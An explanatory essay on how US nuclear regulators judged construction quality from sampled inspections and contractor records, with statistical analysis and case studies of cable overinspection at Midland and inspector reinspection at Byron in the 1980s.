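# How regulators infer construction quality from inspection records and licensee overinspection

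## How a regulator comes to rely on inspections it did not make

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the construction of nuclear power plants to determine whether builders followed the approved design. Before it lets a plant operate, the NRC must judge a very large number of welds, cables, bolts and concrete pours, most of which no NRC employee ever looked at. By then much of the work is hidden, such as reinforcing steel under concrete and pipes under insulation. The NRC therefore relies largely on other people's evidence, above all the records of the companies that built the plant, along with what its own inspectors saw on site.

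The licensee is the company, usually an electricity utility, that holds or seeks permission to build and run the plant. It is legally responsible for safety even where contractors do all the building.

### From the weld to the regulator

A contractor's welder makes a weld on a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The contractor's quality control inspector then checks the weld against a list of requirements, such as its length, its thickness and the absence of cracks. Engineers call each checkable feature an attribute. The inspector signs an inspection record that lists the weld, the requirement and the verdict.

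The licensee then checks the contractor. Its surveillance staff watch some of the work in progress, and its auditors periodically compare the contractor's procedures and records with what the contractor undertook to do. Quality control is the direct inspection and testing of the weld, and quality assurance is the whole system of procedures, inspections, audits and records around it. The NRC's inspectors come last and sample from all of this.

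Hendrie (1978), then the NRC's chairman, called the pattern "pyramidal" in a reply to critics at the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress. Each level checks the ones below it, with the NRC at the top. He wrote that the NRC's inspections were never meant to duplicate or replace the licensee's own controls. He also cited defence in depth, the reactor design principle that a plant should have redundant safety systems so that its safety does not depend on any single part being perfect. This helps to explain why a regulator could accept inspecting only a sample.

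After serious quality failures at several building sites, Congress ordered a study from the NRC. In the resulting report, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (NUREG-1055), Altman, Ankrum and Brach (1984) estimated that NRC inspection covered at most 1 to 2 per cent of the safety-related construction work at a site. They thought that even four or five times the effort could not keep up with several thousand workers.

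Hendrie put the NRC's average on-site inspection time in 1978 at about 430 hours per reactor per year at sites with two reactors, and expected about 780 once inspectors lived near the site. If 3,000 people each worked 2,000 hours a year at such a site, the NRC would have spent one hour there for every 7,000 hours of labour, rising to one for every 3,800 with resident inspectors. The budget office had also refused to fund resident inspectors at every construction site, so the NRC planned to post them only for the last three years of building, when much of the concrete would already be in place.

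### Appendix B and "reasonable assurance"

This arrangement rests on *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets 18 criteria for quality assurance at nuclear plants. The first commercial plants were built without it. CER Corporation's *History of 10CFR50, Appendix B, and Its Impact on Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1993), a consultant's account, traces the demand for such a rule to late 1966. That October, an unauthorised design change caused a partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Two years later, as Altman and colleagues recount, the licensing board for the Zion plant halted its hearings until the utility had a quality assurance programme and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had criteria to judge it by. Those criteria became Appendix B, which took effect in June 1970.

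Five of its provisions matter most for anyone who has to trust an inspection record:

- Criterion I lets the licensee delegate the work of quality assurance to contractors or consultants, but the licensee keeps the responsibility.
- Criteria II and IX deal with competence. The licensee must see to the training of people whose work affects quality, and only qualified personnel may carry out special processes such as welding or nondestructive testing (examining metal without damaging it, for instance by X-ray).
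- Under criterion X, someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it.
- Criterion XVII fixes the minimum content of an inspection record: who inspected, what kind of observation it was, the result, whether the item was acceptable, and what happened about any deficiency.
- Criterion XVIII calls for planned, periodic audits by people with no direct responsibility for the area they audit.

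For independence, criterion X requires only that the inspector and the welder be different people. Both may work for the same contractor and feel the same pressure to finish. Criterion I is meant to address this by having quality assurance staff report to a level of management high enough for "sufficient independence from cost and schedule". The level required depends on how the organisation is structured, which the rule does not specify.

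Appendix B defines quality assurance as the planned and systematic actions needed for "adequate confidence" that a component will work in service, which is not a guarantee that the plant has no defects. Similarly, under section 50.57 of the same regulations, the NRC may issue an operating licence only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. Reasonable assurance means adequate grounds, short of certainty. Neither phrase is defined as a percentage, so two people can disagree about whether the same inspection results meet the standard without either having miscalculated.

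The test also makes the finding depend on what the licensee can show. Altman and colleagues distinguished plants whose builders had assembled parts wrongly from plants whose owners could not demonstrate whether the work was right. A plant in the second group might be sound and still fail to get a licence.

CER Corporation compared plants from before and after 1970 and concluded that Appendix B had a significant positive effect, though it also listed 22 weaknesses in the rule's text, five of them major. A before-and-after comparison can do little more than suggest such an effect, because designers and operators were also learning from experience over the same years. Appendix B remains in force, but NRC (2026) proposed on 1 July that licensees could choose a different quality assurance framework. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the alternative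 would remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", which would end one of the few direct checks the regulator makes below the level of the licensee.

### How the NRC reasoned from its sample

According to Hendrie, the inspectors first spot-checked instructions and drawings to see whether these matched the licence requirements and gave workers enough guidance. Then they watched some of the work to see whether people followed the instructions. Finally, they read records of both the work they had watched and work they had not.

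The regulator's confidence depends mostly on that last step. If an inspector watches ten welds and the ten records match what the inspector saw, the record-keeping system looks accurate, and the inspector extends that trust to the records of the thousand welds nobody from the NRC watched. This inference is reasonable, and probably unavoidable for a small staff, but it assumes that people weld and fill in forms the same way whether or not a federal inspector is present. Hendrie mentions elsewhere in the letter, as a point in the programme's favour, that NRC inspectors had begun to wear distinctive clothing so that workers with concerns could find them, but the clothing also made it easier for other workers to see an inspector coming.

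*Light Water Reactor Inspection Program* (1986), the NRC's standing instructions to its inspectors, better known as Manual Chapter 2512, describes an "audit type of inspection program" and calls its contents the minimum necessary for "an acceptable level of confidence" in the quality of construction. It states that the procedures cover only a small sample of the licensee's activities. An inspector who finds a fault must therefore decide whether it is isolated or a symptom of a wider problem. If it appears to be a symptom, the NRC should make the licensee demonstrate that it has not lost control of that area of work.

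Under the 1986 edition, inspectors were also to spend most of their time on hardware and less on procedures and records. The edition did not fix every sample size or inspection frequency, and it let the amount of inspection vary with the licensee's past performance. (In the programme it later used at Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the NRC planned inspection hours in advance.) The flexibility of the 1986 edition makes sense for finding problems, but it makes it harder to draw conclusions about the whole plant from the results, because inspectors went where they expected to find something or where they had time to go.

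### The 1978 audit

GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Needs To Aggressively Monitor and Independently Evaluate Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (1978) criticised an earlier version of this programme. It reported that NRC inspectors did little independent testing, spent little time watching construction, relied heavily on the utilities' self-evaluations, and did not routinely talk to construction workers. GAO also reviewed 45 items from NRC inspection reports and judged 31 deficient because of poor reporting, inattention to detail, inadequate investigation, or acceptance of a licensee's inadequate response to a known fault.

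The 31 out of 45 finding concerns the NRC's paperwork and follow-up. It does not measure the defect rate of welds or cables, and the plant behind each of those reports could have been in good order. But it weakens the top of the pyramid, because anyone who later relied on the NRC's own records would be relying on documents of this quality.

Checks at the contractor level seemed no more independent. According to LegiStorm's *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants*, a summary of GAO's later testimony on the same findings, the contractor normally decided on the remedy for a construction fault, carried it out, reinspected the result and accepted it. NRC inspectors spent much of their time on site reading documents and the utilities' audit reports.

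Hendrie accepted what he called the basic thrust of the audit and said that a revised programme, approved in 1977, would already bring more direct observation and measurement. But he disputed some particulars. The NRC's inspection office considered nearly all the reporting errors that GAO found unimportant. He said regional inspectors spent 27 to 28 per cent of their working hours on site, where GAO had counted 22. He also argued that an inspector could reasonably close a deficient item before the licensee had finished every hardware change, provided that the cause was corrected and the quality assurance programme controlled the remaining work.

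He also declined to make inspectors keep their field notes, because writing notes fit for a third party to read would take time away from inspecting. The notes had no official status, and an inspector could throw them away once the report was done. This was a real trade-off for an agency with so few inspection hours, but it meant that if anyone came to doubt an NRC report, there might be no notes to check it against. The argument about closing items early shows the circular reasoning that GAO was worried about, because the regulator accepted unfinished repairs on the strength of the licensee's quality assurance programme, which was one of the things the regulator was supposed to test.

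### How much a clean sample proves

A small sample can support a strong conclusion. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all the welds in a plant are defective, and an inspector picks *n* of them at random. The chance that every one of them is sound is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the welds are defective, a random sample of 59 will contain no defective welds with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. An inspector who examines 59 randomly chosen welds and finds no defects can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent are defective. A sample of 58 is slightly too small. If the inspector finds one defective weld, the same conclusion requires a sample of 93.

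The size of the plant has little effect on how precisely a random sample can estimate the defect rate, provided that the sample is a small part of the whole. The NRC's 1 to 2 per cent would then be more than enough. If a random sample of 1,000 welds at a site with 100,000 contained no defects, the inspector could infer a defect rate below about 0.3 per cent. But this inference depends on conditions that are hard to meet at a building site.

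To judge all the work from a sample, a regulator first has to choose the sample at random. NRC inspectors mostly chose by judgment, which may well find more defects than random selection would but leaves no way to calculate how many remain. GAO had urged the commission to select component suppliers statistically so that it could draw conclusions about the whole industry. Hendrie agreed to pick some suppliers at random, but his stated reason was that every supplier should have a chance of being inspected.

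The defects also have to be spread among the plant's welds. If one badly trained crew made all the bad welds, inspecting 59 welds from other crews would not find them. The inspector must also recognise a defect on sight. An inspector who catches only 80 per cent of defects has a 9 per cent chance of passing all 59 welds in a plant where 5 per cent are bad, so the confidence drops from 95 to 91 per cent, and it takes 74 clean welds to bring it back to 95.

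Even when every condition holds, a bound of 5 per cent is loose, allowing almost 500 bad welds in a plant with 10,000 safety-related ones. No sample size can settle whether that is reasonable assurance, because this is an engineering question that depends on where the bad welds are and what happens if they fail.

### When the second check reads the first one's paperwork

The pyramid is appealing because a second inspection can catch most of the defects that the first one missed. If a half-built plant has 1,000 defects and the contractor's inspectors catch 80 per cent of them, 200 remain. If the licensee's inspectors then examine the same work afresh, with gauges and lamps, and catch 80 per cent of those, 40 remain. Together, the two checks miss 4 per cent of the defects (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20 per cent for one check alone.

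Now suppose that the licensee's staff stay in the office and read the contractor's inspection records. The 200 defects that the first inspectors missed are recorded as acceptable welds, all properly signed. A careful reader may find a missing form or an inspector whose qualification had lapsed, which is useful because it identifies work that needs another look. But all 200 defects may remain, because the records contain no trace of them. The miss rate can stay at 20 per cent however many more people read the same forms.

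Most real second checks fall somewhere between the two. An inspector who looks at the actual weld but uses the same poor checklist, or looks through the same coat of paint, tends to overlook what the first inspector overlooked. If the second inspector catches only 40 per cent of the 200 leftover defects, 120 of the original 1,000 remain, a miss rate of 12 per cent. The value of a second check depends on how often it misses defects that the first check also missed, which is hard to know without opening up the work and looking.

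This is why repeating physical tests and inspections matters so much. Hendrie said the NRC was considering confirmatory measurements, in which it would have a few tests, such as radiographs, done again after the contractor had accepted the work. A licensee can do the same on a larger scale through overinspection, which is a second inspection of work that the contractor's inspectors have already passed. The owner of the Midland plant in Michigan did this with its cables in the early 1980s.

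### Layers that fail together

The 1984 study for Congress gives a reason to expect failures in different layers to coincide. Over fifteen months, Altman and colleagues and their contractors examined six construction projects, some troubled and some apparently successful, and tried out audits by independent firms at four sites. They also studied the NRC's organisation and the quality programmes of other industries and countries. Nine people from outside the agency commented during the work.

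The study's main conclusion was that the troubled projects shared a root cause in utility managers who failed, or were unable, to run a system that kept the whole project under control. Several of these managers had successfully built coal or oil plants and underestimated how different a nuclear plant would be. Poor craftsmanship contributed at some sites, but the study attributed that to management too, because workers lacked the right tools or materials, designs changed after the work was done, and inspections came at the wrong time.

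The study compared the troubled projects with successful ones, which reduces the risk that investigators blamed managers simply because they knew a project had gone badly. At several of the troubled projects, planning, scheduling and procurement had broken down along with quality assurance, as one would expect if the trouble started at the top. But six projects are a small sample, and the study did not try to measure how effective quality assurance programmes were or how far the faults had affected safety.

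If the diagnosis is right, the 4 per cent calculated above is too optimistic for the plants where it matters, because weak management weakens every layer of checking beneath the regulator at once. The same executives set the budgets for the quality control inspectors and the auditors, and both groups work under the same schedule pressure.

Altman and colleagues acknowledged that their own agency, the NRC, had been slow to see the problem. It had assumed that licensees were all about equally competent. Its inspectors visited intermittently, focused heavily on paperwork, and took a long time to recognize that scattered findings pointed to a failing project. Construction faults also seemed less urgent than faults at a running reactor, because an unfinished plant posed no immediate danger to the public and people expected start-up testing to catch any remaining faults.

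There is less evidence on the auditors themselves, and the most striking comes from a critic, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group whose campaigns include nuclear safety. For the group's study of ten operating plants, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Lochbaum (1998) reviewed about 50 owners' reports and 25 NRC reports per plant to identify who had found each problem. Of more than 200 problems, the plants' internal auditors had found none, while NRC inspectors had found 16 per cent and workers running tests 15 per cent. Lochbaum concluded that the auditors were looking at minor matters and missing the serious ones.

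Even if the figures are right, the conclusion may be too strong. The figures come from operating plants, where auditors have different things to check than on a construction site. The count also relies on public reports, and Lochbaum acknowledges that successes may go unreported. If an auditor spots a bad procedure before it causes trouble, the catch may not appear in the files Lochbaum read. If the 200 cases were a random sample, a count of zero would mean, by the formula used for the welds, that auditors find fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the problems that end up in public reports. The reports cannot show how many problems auditors stop before that point.

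## Midland: a regulator's confidence and the licensee's cable overinspection, 1981 to 1984

In the late 1970s, Consumers Power Company was building two reactors at Midland, Michigan, with Bechtel as its main contractor, when the soil under some of the plant's buildings settled. For the repair, the company had to dig beneath safety-related buildings and support them from below while work on both reactors continued. In 1981 a licensing board, the panel of judges that hears disputes over nuclear permits, was considering whether to trust the company's quality assurance for the repair and for the rest of the plant.

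### What 480 hours of inspection covered

Nine NRC inspectors visited the site from 18 to 22 May 1981 and spent 480 inspector-hours on the inspection (NRC, 1981). That was more than half a year's inspection for a two-reactor site, based on the averages Hendrie had given for 1978. The team inspected 18 areas and found violations in eight.

The inspectors spent much of their time on interviews and records. Two of them interviewed the managers of both companies, mostly one at a time, and several quality control inspectors. They judged the managers capable, with positive attitudes, and concluded that Consumers Power was in control of the site. Their colleagues read more than 100 nonconformance reports, which record work that departs from a requirement. Bechtel was now closing these reports in about two and a half months, down from eight.

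In the smaller hardware checks, the team looked over about 370 cable terminations (the points where wires join equipment) and about 100 pipe supports, and examined ten of the supports in depth. At least five of the ten violated a specification, although Bechtel's quality control inspectors had accepted them. On one, someone had drilled a hole 5 inches from an anchor bolt where the specification required 7. Ten supports are too few to estimate a defect rate for the plant, but wrongly accepting at least five of them is a poor result for the people who signed the records.

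The inspectors picked eight cables at random, checked their installation and inspection records, and compared the connections at the ends with the drawings. They found nothing wrong, but the faults that emerged the following year lay along the routes between the ends, which the inspectors had not traced. Even if they had traced all eight routes, they would have had a two-in-three chance of finding no fault in a plant where 5 per cent of cables were misrouted.

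Some of the worst findings concerned how Consumers Power responded to its own data. The company counted deficiencies every month, and when a count rose, its quality assurance staff asked Bechtel's site manager in writing for an explanation or a remedy. One count of mechanical deficiencies went from about 12 to 75 and then to 125. The staff wrote two letters about it, but the NRC inspectors could find no reply to either, and everyone assumed the site manager had never written one. In March 1981 an electrical count fell from 60 to 15, and the staff attributed the drop to a corrective action that Bechtel did not take until the last day of that month.

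In the same month, workers installed anchor bolts 18 times without waiting for an inspector to check whether the drilling had cut the reinforcing steel. This is hard to check once a bolt is in. The site's staff closed the resulting reports by checking how tight the bolts were, which does not show whether the steel was cut.

The team had spent its 480 hours checking whether the managers seemed competent, whether the new organisation existed in practice, and whether people were processing reports. It had not measured how many defects Bechtel's inspectors were letting through, and it could not test quality assurance for the soils repair because most of that work had not yet been done. The team warned that the civil engineering quality assurance staff lacked the experience for the repair, and Consumers Power promised to add qualified people before the complex work began.

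### Keppler's testimony of July 1981

James Keppler, the head of the NRC's regional office, joined the team for its last two days and testified before the licensing board on 13 July. *Testimony of James G. Keppler with Respect to Quality Assurance* (Keppler, 1982) later summarised what he had told the board. He had said that there were many significant deficiencies, some of which the company should have found sooner, but that they did not amount to a breakdown because the company had eventually found and corrected them. He was confident that the quality assurance programme would work for both the soils repair and the remaining construction.

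He relied partly on the May inspection and partly on an August 1980 reorganisation. According to NRC testimony from the proceeding, Consumers Power had merged its quality assurance staff with Bechtel's into one department to make it clearer who was accountable.

The inspection gave grounds for thinking that the managers were able and that the paperwork had improved, but Keppler's conclusion went further. Whether the managers would control a difficult excavation could only be predicted, because the work had hardly begun, and the most relevant finding, that the civil staff were inexperienced, suggested that they might not. The argument that the company caught its defects in the end is also incomplete, because it leaves out any defects that nobody caught.

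### Inspectors with a few hours' training

During the May inspection, the NRC team had noticed that Consumers Power's staff kept finding faults in work that Bechtel's quality control had already accepted, so it asked for the personnel files of three of the Bechtel inspectors involved. One had a two-year business degree and had worked as a salesman and a field engineer, but had no experience in quality control. Bechtel certified this person to inspect cable installation two weeks after hiring, with three hours of documented training. The other two inspectors had four and five hours of training on record.

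Appendix B requires training but does not say how much, and under the standard the NRC applied, an inspector could show equivalent competence in place of the usual education and experience. But Bechtel examined its inspectors orally and by watching them in the field, which left no test papers to review. The NRC team could not tell from the files whether these inspectors' past inspections were acceptable, so it called their acceptability "indeterminate" and asked Consumers Power to audit the certifications.

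The NRC was not satisfied with the first audit, in June 1981, and asked for a second audit and an overinspection of some of the installed work. The overinspection was the more useful request, because a better file on an inspector is little evidence of whether a cable already in its tray was installed correctly. In January 1982 Gardner, one of the May inspectors, told the licensing board that the matter was still open (Gardner 1982, *Testimony of Ronald N. Gardner Concerning the Qualifications of Bechtel QC Personnel*).

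Bechtel's *Report on Cable Installation* (1982) gives the results of the overinspection, which covered work that nine Bechtel inspectors had passed. The NRC had questioned the certification of four of them, and Consumers Power's own nonconformance reports had put the other five's inspections in doubt. The overinspectors rechecked 1,084 cables, 282 terminations and two tray supports. The joint quality assurance department did 834 of the cables. Bechtel's quality control department, where the nine inspectors worked, did the other 250, nearly a quarter of the total, using people outside that group, after an NRC official agreed to this by telephone.

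Each cable had a specified route, a list of numbered trays and conduits it should pass through. The overinspectors found that 55 of the 1,084 cables left their route at one or more points. Their February report had put the number at 61. Bechtel's engineers reviewed the individual cases and found that the overinspectors had written down several routes wrongly and listed one cable that was where it should be.

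### Two denominators

Fifty-five cables out of 1,084 is 5.07 per cent. The quality assurance department calculated a second figure by counting 24 attributes for each cable. Fifteen were points along the route, and the other nine included colour markings, identification tags, the tightest bend and any damage. That gave 24 × 1,084 = 26,016 attributes, of which 157, or 0.60 per cent, were nonconforming. Ninety-one of these were wrong routing points, and 66 were wrong records of the reel the cable came from.

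The same inspection supports several rates:

| What is counted | Nonconforming | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 157 | 26,016 | 0.60% |
| Routing points only | 91 | 16,260 | 0.56% |
| Cables off their route | 55 | 1,084 | 5.07% |
| Cables with a wrong reel record | 66 | 1,084 | 6.1% |
| Cables with a type of routing fault that might do harm elsewhere | 17 | 1,084 | 1.6% |

The 0.60 per cent rate assumes an average of 15 routing points per cable. Nobody counted the points, but the department considered this estimate conservative. With the same 55 cables in the wrong place, the rate would be 0.76 per cent if the true average were 10 and 0.37 per cent if it were 30. Counting more features that workers seldom get wrong can always lower an attribute rate.

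Two of Keppler's division directors, C. E. Norelius and R. L. Spessard, objected to this way of counting in a memo of 21 June 1982, which Keppler attached to his later testimony. They were writing about pipe supports, for which Consumers Power had reported results in the same way. Suppose an inspector checks 50 features of a hanger and finds one bad, and that one is enough to make the hanger defective. The defect rate by feature is 2 per cent. If a hundred hangers each had one such defect, the rate would still be 2 per cent, although all hundred hangers would be defective.

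The resident inspector, R. J. Cook, made a related complaint a month later. The company's trend data on hanger welds were so diluted that he could not work out how many hangers were unsatisfactory.

For safety purposes, counting cables is better than counting attributes, because one wrong tray can be enough to overheat a cable or expose it to interference. But the figure of 5.07 per cent understates the share of cables with something wrong, because it leaves out the reel records. Each cable had one reel record, so 66 cables had a wrong one. Depending on how far the two groups overlap, between 66 and 121 cables (6 to 11 per cent) had at least one nonconforming attribute. Norelius and Spessard thought that the company's word "misrouting" might make the faults sound more significant than they were.

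The faults also came in clusters. If the 91 wrong routing points had fallen at random, they would have affected about 87 cables, not 55. Sixteen instrument cables, for example, had gone into the same wrong conduit. It is risky to apply the 5 per cent to the rest of the plant, both because of this clustering and because the NRC and the company had chosen these cables out of doubt about the inspectors.

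None of the rates shows whether the nine inspectors were any good, the question that prompted the exercise, because that depends on how many faults there were to find. Inspectors who sent back five of 60 misrouted cables would have left 55 in place, as would inspectors who sent back 495 of 550, but the first result would make them nearly useless and the second would mean they caught nine in ten. The quality assurance department nevertheless cited its results as grounds for believing that Bechtel's certification process had been adequate.

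### "Use as is"

An engineer who gives a fault the disposition "use as is" accepts the item as the inspector found it and changes the drawing to match. This can be sensible, because pulling a misrouted cable out of a crowded tray may damage the cables around it, for little benefit if its actual route is harmless. But the disposition closes the nonconformance report without anyone touching the hardware, so whether the decision is sound depends on the engineer's reasons.

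For each fault, Bechtel's engineers first considered whether the cable affected safety where it lay, and concluded that none of the 55 did. They then assumed that the same type of mistake had gone undetected elsewhere in the plant. This second step was the best part of the company's case, because it dealt with the cables that the overinspectors had not reached.

The engineers cleared 38 of the 55 on that test. Five cables had skipped part of their route without entering any other tray, which left the skipped trays cooler than the design assumed. Eight ran a short way through open air near a motor control centre, which a drawing with higher authority allowed. Five ran a short distance into a neighbouring tray, where the planned fire wrapping would cover them. In four cases Bechtel expected later construction steps to expose the mistake, for example when an electrician tried to connect a cable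 that ended in the wrong place.

The reasoning about the 16 instrument cables was weaker. Bechtel explained that designers had renumbered and moved the conduits several times, partly because a steel beam was in the way, and that the confusion was unique to that spot. That may well have been true, but the company had not inspected the remaining cables, so it had little basis for saying that nothing similar had happened to them.

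The other 17 cables had types of fault that Bechtel agreed could matter elsewhere. Six had entered the wrong tray where one raceway met another, a mistake that elsewhere could put power and instrument cables together. Eleven ran through trays whose heat calculations did not include them, which matters most where a tray is very full or fire wrapping traps the heat. To address the first type, Bechtel proposed to inspect every transition between raceways in the plant. For the second, it proposed to identify the trays at risk with a new heat analysis and then count the cables in them.

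The overinspectors found no cables from different safety channels mixed together, which would have been a more serious fault because the channels are supposed to back each other up. Bechtel credited the coloured cable jackets, which let workers and inspectors see such a mistake at a glance. The colour doesn't show when a cable is in the wrong tray within its own channel, so it is less surprising that inspectors passed those errors.

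The report is inconsistent about how many cables workers rerouted. According to the main text, Bechtel accepted 52 of the 55 cables as they were and sent three for rework. An attachment from March 1982 lists 12 attributes for rework, on ten cables and two terminations. The most likely explanation is that seven of the ten cables were among the 16 instrument cables. Project engineers had first called the route of those 16 unacceptable and ordered them moved, and later argued that leaving them would do no harm, so the main text may count only the other three. But a table in another attachment seems to mark four cables as reworked, and Bechtel did not explain the difference. The March 1982 attachment's total is also wrong, because its 157 nonconforming attributes were all on cable pulls and should not include two terminations.

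Consumers Power and Bechtel presented their approach to the NRC on 14 May 1982. According to Bechtel's minutes, the NRC generally favoured it but set conditions. The main one was that the company repeat the remaining 57 per cent of one inspector's cable inspections, as it had already done for the other 43 per cent. Consumers Power agreed three days later.

Norelius attended that meeting. Five weeks later he and Spessard wrote that the company had completed only part of the reinspection, even after finding problems, and seemed inclined to accept that 5 per cent of cables might be misrouted. They saw a pattern of "doing a partial job and then writing up a detailed study" to explain why that was enough. They thought the studies often raised more questions than they answered, and that the company would have done better to fix the problem.

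The criticism was a little unfair to the cable report, which did propose new inspections aimed at the faults most likely to matter, and by then the company had agreed to finish checking the one inspector's cables. But it holds for the rest. Although an engineer can show by analysis that a known fault is harmless, only tracing more cables would have revealed what kinds of mistake the untraced ones contained.

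### How the confidence gave way

Keppler learned in April 1982, at a public meeting on the NRC's periodic rating of the company, that matters had not gone as he had told the board. The staff had rated the soils work from July 1980 to June 1981 as Category III, the lowest acceptable rating. Cook said at the meeting that he would still give it a III, and he made similar comments about other work. Keppler had expected a I or a II by then, and was certain that he had left the board with the same impression. The rating period had ended less than two weeks before he testified, so the III covered the months that had made him confident.

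He asked his division directors what was wrong, and they answered in the June memo. Besides the cables and hangers, they described workers drilling into safety-related utilities during the soils work. They recommended that an independent contractor verify the design and construction, and suggested that the company consider concentrating on one reactor.

Cook's memo of 23 July listed 17 signs of poor performance, with the cable overinspection first. The company had found weaknesses in the original inspections, he wrote, but had not expanded the overinspection enough to resolve them. He also listed what crews had hit while drilling for the soils repair, including safety-related electrical ducts and a 72-inch water line. He found it most damning that the NRC's own effort at Midland had been "purely reactive" for about a year. He wondered what a rigorous programme of routine inspection would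 find if problems like these came up without one. The period he described began at about the time of Keppler's first testimony.

The staff disagreed on a remedy. Keppler and officials from headquarters favoured outside reviewers for past and current work. The inspectors who knew the site best objected that nobody had yet identified the causes of the trouble, and asked for more NRC inspection and a stronger quality organisation at the company. Keppler had already set up a special office to oversee Midland and one other troubled plant. The office's staff had the company stop the soils work in August and again in September.

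In his supplementary testimony of 29 October 1982, Keppler told the board that he still thought the soils work could go on, but for different reasons. He had relied in 1981 on the company's organisation, and now relied on independent reviews, more NRC inspection and a rule that his staff must authorise each piece of soils work in advance. The last two were already in place, but the NRC was still considering what the independent reviews should cover and who should do them.

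That same month his inspectors began to examine a year's worth of work in the diesel generator building, the service water building and other safety-related areas. This direct look at finished work was closer to what Cook had asked for. In December 1982 Consumers Power halted most safety-related construction, and in 1983 the NRC penalised the company for its quality assurance failures. *Quality Assurance at the Midland Nuclear Powerplant* (1983) records a hearing held that June by the House Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment. The chairman, Morris Udall, called what had happened a breakdown, the word Keppler had rejected two years earlier.

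Consumers Power abandoned the nuclear plant in 1984 before either reactor ran, so nobody could learn from operation whether Bechtel was right that the 55 cables were harmless.

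## Byron: repeating inspections to test the inspectors, 1982 to 1984

In the spring of 1982, a special NRC team examined in depth the construction of two reactors that Commonwealth Edison was finishing at Byron, in northern Illinois. The team found no serious defects, but it also found poor evidence that the contractors' quality control inspectors were qualified. It had seen only part of the plant and depended on those inspectors for the rest, so it could not rule out that they had passed bad work.

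According to an appeal board ruling (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984), the team checked nine inspectors' files at Hatfield Electric Company, the electrical contractor. Three lacked a certification evaluation sheet, one had no record of an examination or work sample, and two did not fully justify the level of inspection the inspector was doing. At Hunter Corporation, which installed the piping, two of seven files did not show that the inspector had equivalent experience. Eight companies had problems of this kind.

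Edison had its contractors adopt stricter certification rules by September 1982 and recertify the inspectors who were still on site. But safety-related construction had begun in 1976, and some of the earlier inspectors had left. Edison therefore ran a reinspection programme from early 1983 to January 1984 to find out whether the old inspections could be trusted. The programme covered the work of 110 of the 356 inspectors, compared with nine inspectors in the Midland overinspection.

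### How the programme worked

Commonwealth Edison's *Summary of the Testimony of Louis O. Del George on Contention 1* (1984) sets out the rules. Del George, an assistant vice-president, had managed the programme's development. It covered eight of the 19 contractors with safety-related work, and those eight accounted for about 93 per cent of that work. It went as follows:

1. Edison chose the inspectors. For six contractors, it listed everyone by date of certification and took the first name and every fifth name after that. The NRC's senior resident inspector then added two to four names per contractor, so that the sample would include anyone the NRC had doubts about. At the other two contractors, Edison took everyone with work that could be reinspected.
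2. The contractor searched its records for everything the inspector had checked in the first 90 days on the job, and had to recheck whatever was accessible and "recreatable". Staff had to put up scaffolding and strip off paint, insulation or fireproofing if necessary, but did not have to break concrete. Work was not recreatable if someone had altered it since the inspection or if the records did not show who had inspected it.
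3. A different inspector, certified under the new rules, repeated each inspection to the original criteria or stricter ones. The item counted as acceptable if the second inspector agreed with the condition on the original record.
4. To pass, an inspector needed 95 per cent agreement on objective attributes, such as dimensions, and 90 per cent on visual weld inspection, which Edison treated as subjective.
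5. If an inspector failed, the contractor rechecked the same type of work from the next 90 days. After a second failure, it rechecked all the inspector's remaining work of that type, and Edison added up to 50 per cent more inspectors to the contractor's sample.
6. If a failing inspector had done no later work, the next person on the list took that inspector's place.

Edison set the pass marks by judgment. It allowed 5 per cent for human error and another 5 per cent for welds, because competent people can disagree about whether a weld has too many gas holes or has spilled over its edge without fusing. It chose the inspectors' first 90 days of work because it expected beginners to make the most mistakes, which would make the test harder to pass.

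The grading was strict about measurements. If the first inspector recorded a distance of 3 feet 2 inches and the second measured 3 feet 1 5/16 inches, the item counted as a discrepancy even when both figures were within the drawing's tolerance.

According to Commonwealth Edison's *Summary of Direct Testimony of Richard P. Tuetken* (1984), 152 reinspectors spent about 80,000 hours checking more than 202,000 items. Tuetken was the construction manager in charge of the work. At their average rate for 1978, NRC inspectors would have needed more than 90 years to spend that many hours at a two-reactor site.

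### What the reinspectors found

The later legal argument concerned Hatfield, Hunter and Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, an independent testing company that inspected welds and anchors for other contractors.

| Contractor | Inspectors rechecked | Objective items | Agreement | Weld items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield | 23 of 86 | 60,245 | 96.5% | 27,538 | 92.8% |
| Hunter | 22 of 84 | 69,624 | 99.0% | 3,725 | 97.1% |
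| Pittsburgh | 23 of 85 | about 6,100 | 98.9% | about 6,100 | about 85% |

(Del George's testimony gives Pittsburgh's two totals as 6,016 and 6,137 but is inconsistent about which is which.)

Every sampled inspector at the three companies passed on objective attributes. Five failed on welds from their first 90 days: one at Hatfield, one at Hunter and three at Pittsburgh. Four of the five had done no later inspections, so Edison called their qualifications "indeterminate" and tested substitute inspectors, who all passed. The fifth, at Pittsburgh, failed a second time. The company then rechecked the rest of that inspector's accessible welds, and the accessible work from the first 90 days of every other Pittsburgh weld inspector. All the other inspectors passed.

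Edison could therefore say accurately that every Hatfield and Hunter inspector with enough work to judge had passed, but this depended on a rule that nobody was unqualified until they had failed twice. A substitute's good result is no evidence about the inspector who failed. Edison did keep the four inspectors' results in its data and had engineers evaluate the discrepancies.

The weld figures also depend on a third inspection. Inspectors from the plant's designer, Sargent & Lundy, and from Daniels Construction Company re-examined the welds that the reinspectors had rejected. They judged 1,150 of Hatfield's 3,136 rejected welds to be acceptable, which raised Hatfield's overall agreement rate from 88.6 to 92.8 per cent. The pass mark of 90 applied to individual inspectors, so the lower figure would not by itself have failed the company. Because the review covered only rejected welds, it could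 raise scores but not lower them.

Pittsburgh's rate stayed at about 85 per cent even after this review. Nearly all the individual inspectors passed, so the rate can be that low only because the total still included the failing inspectors' welds.

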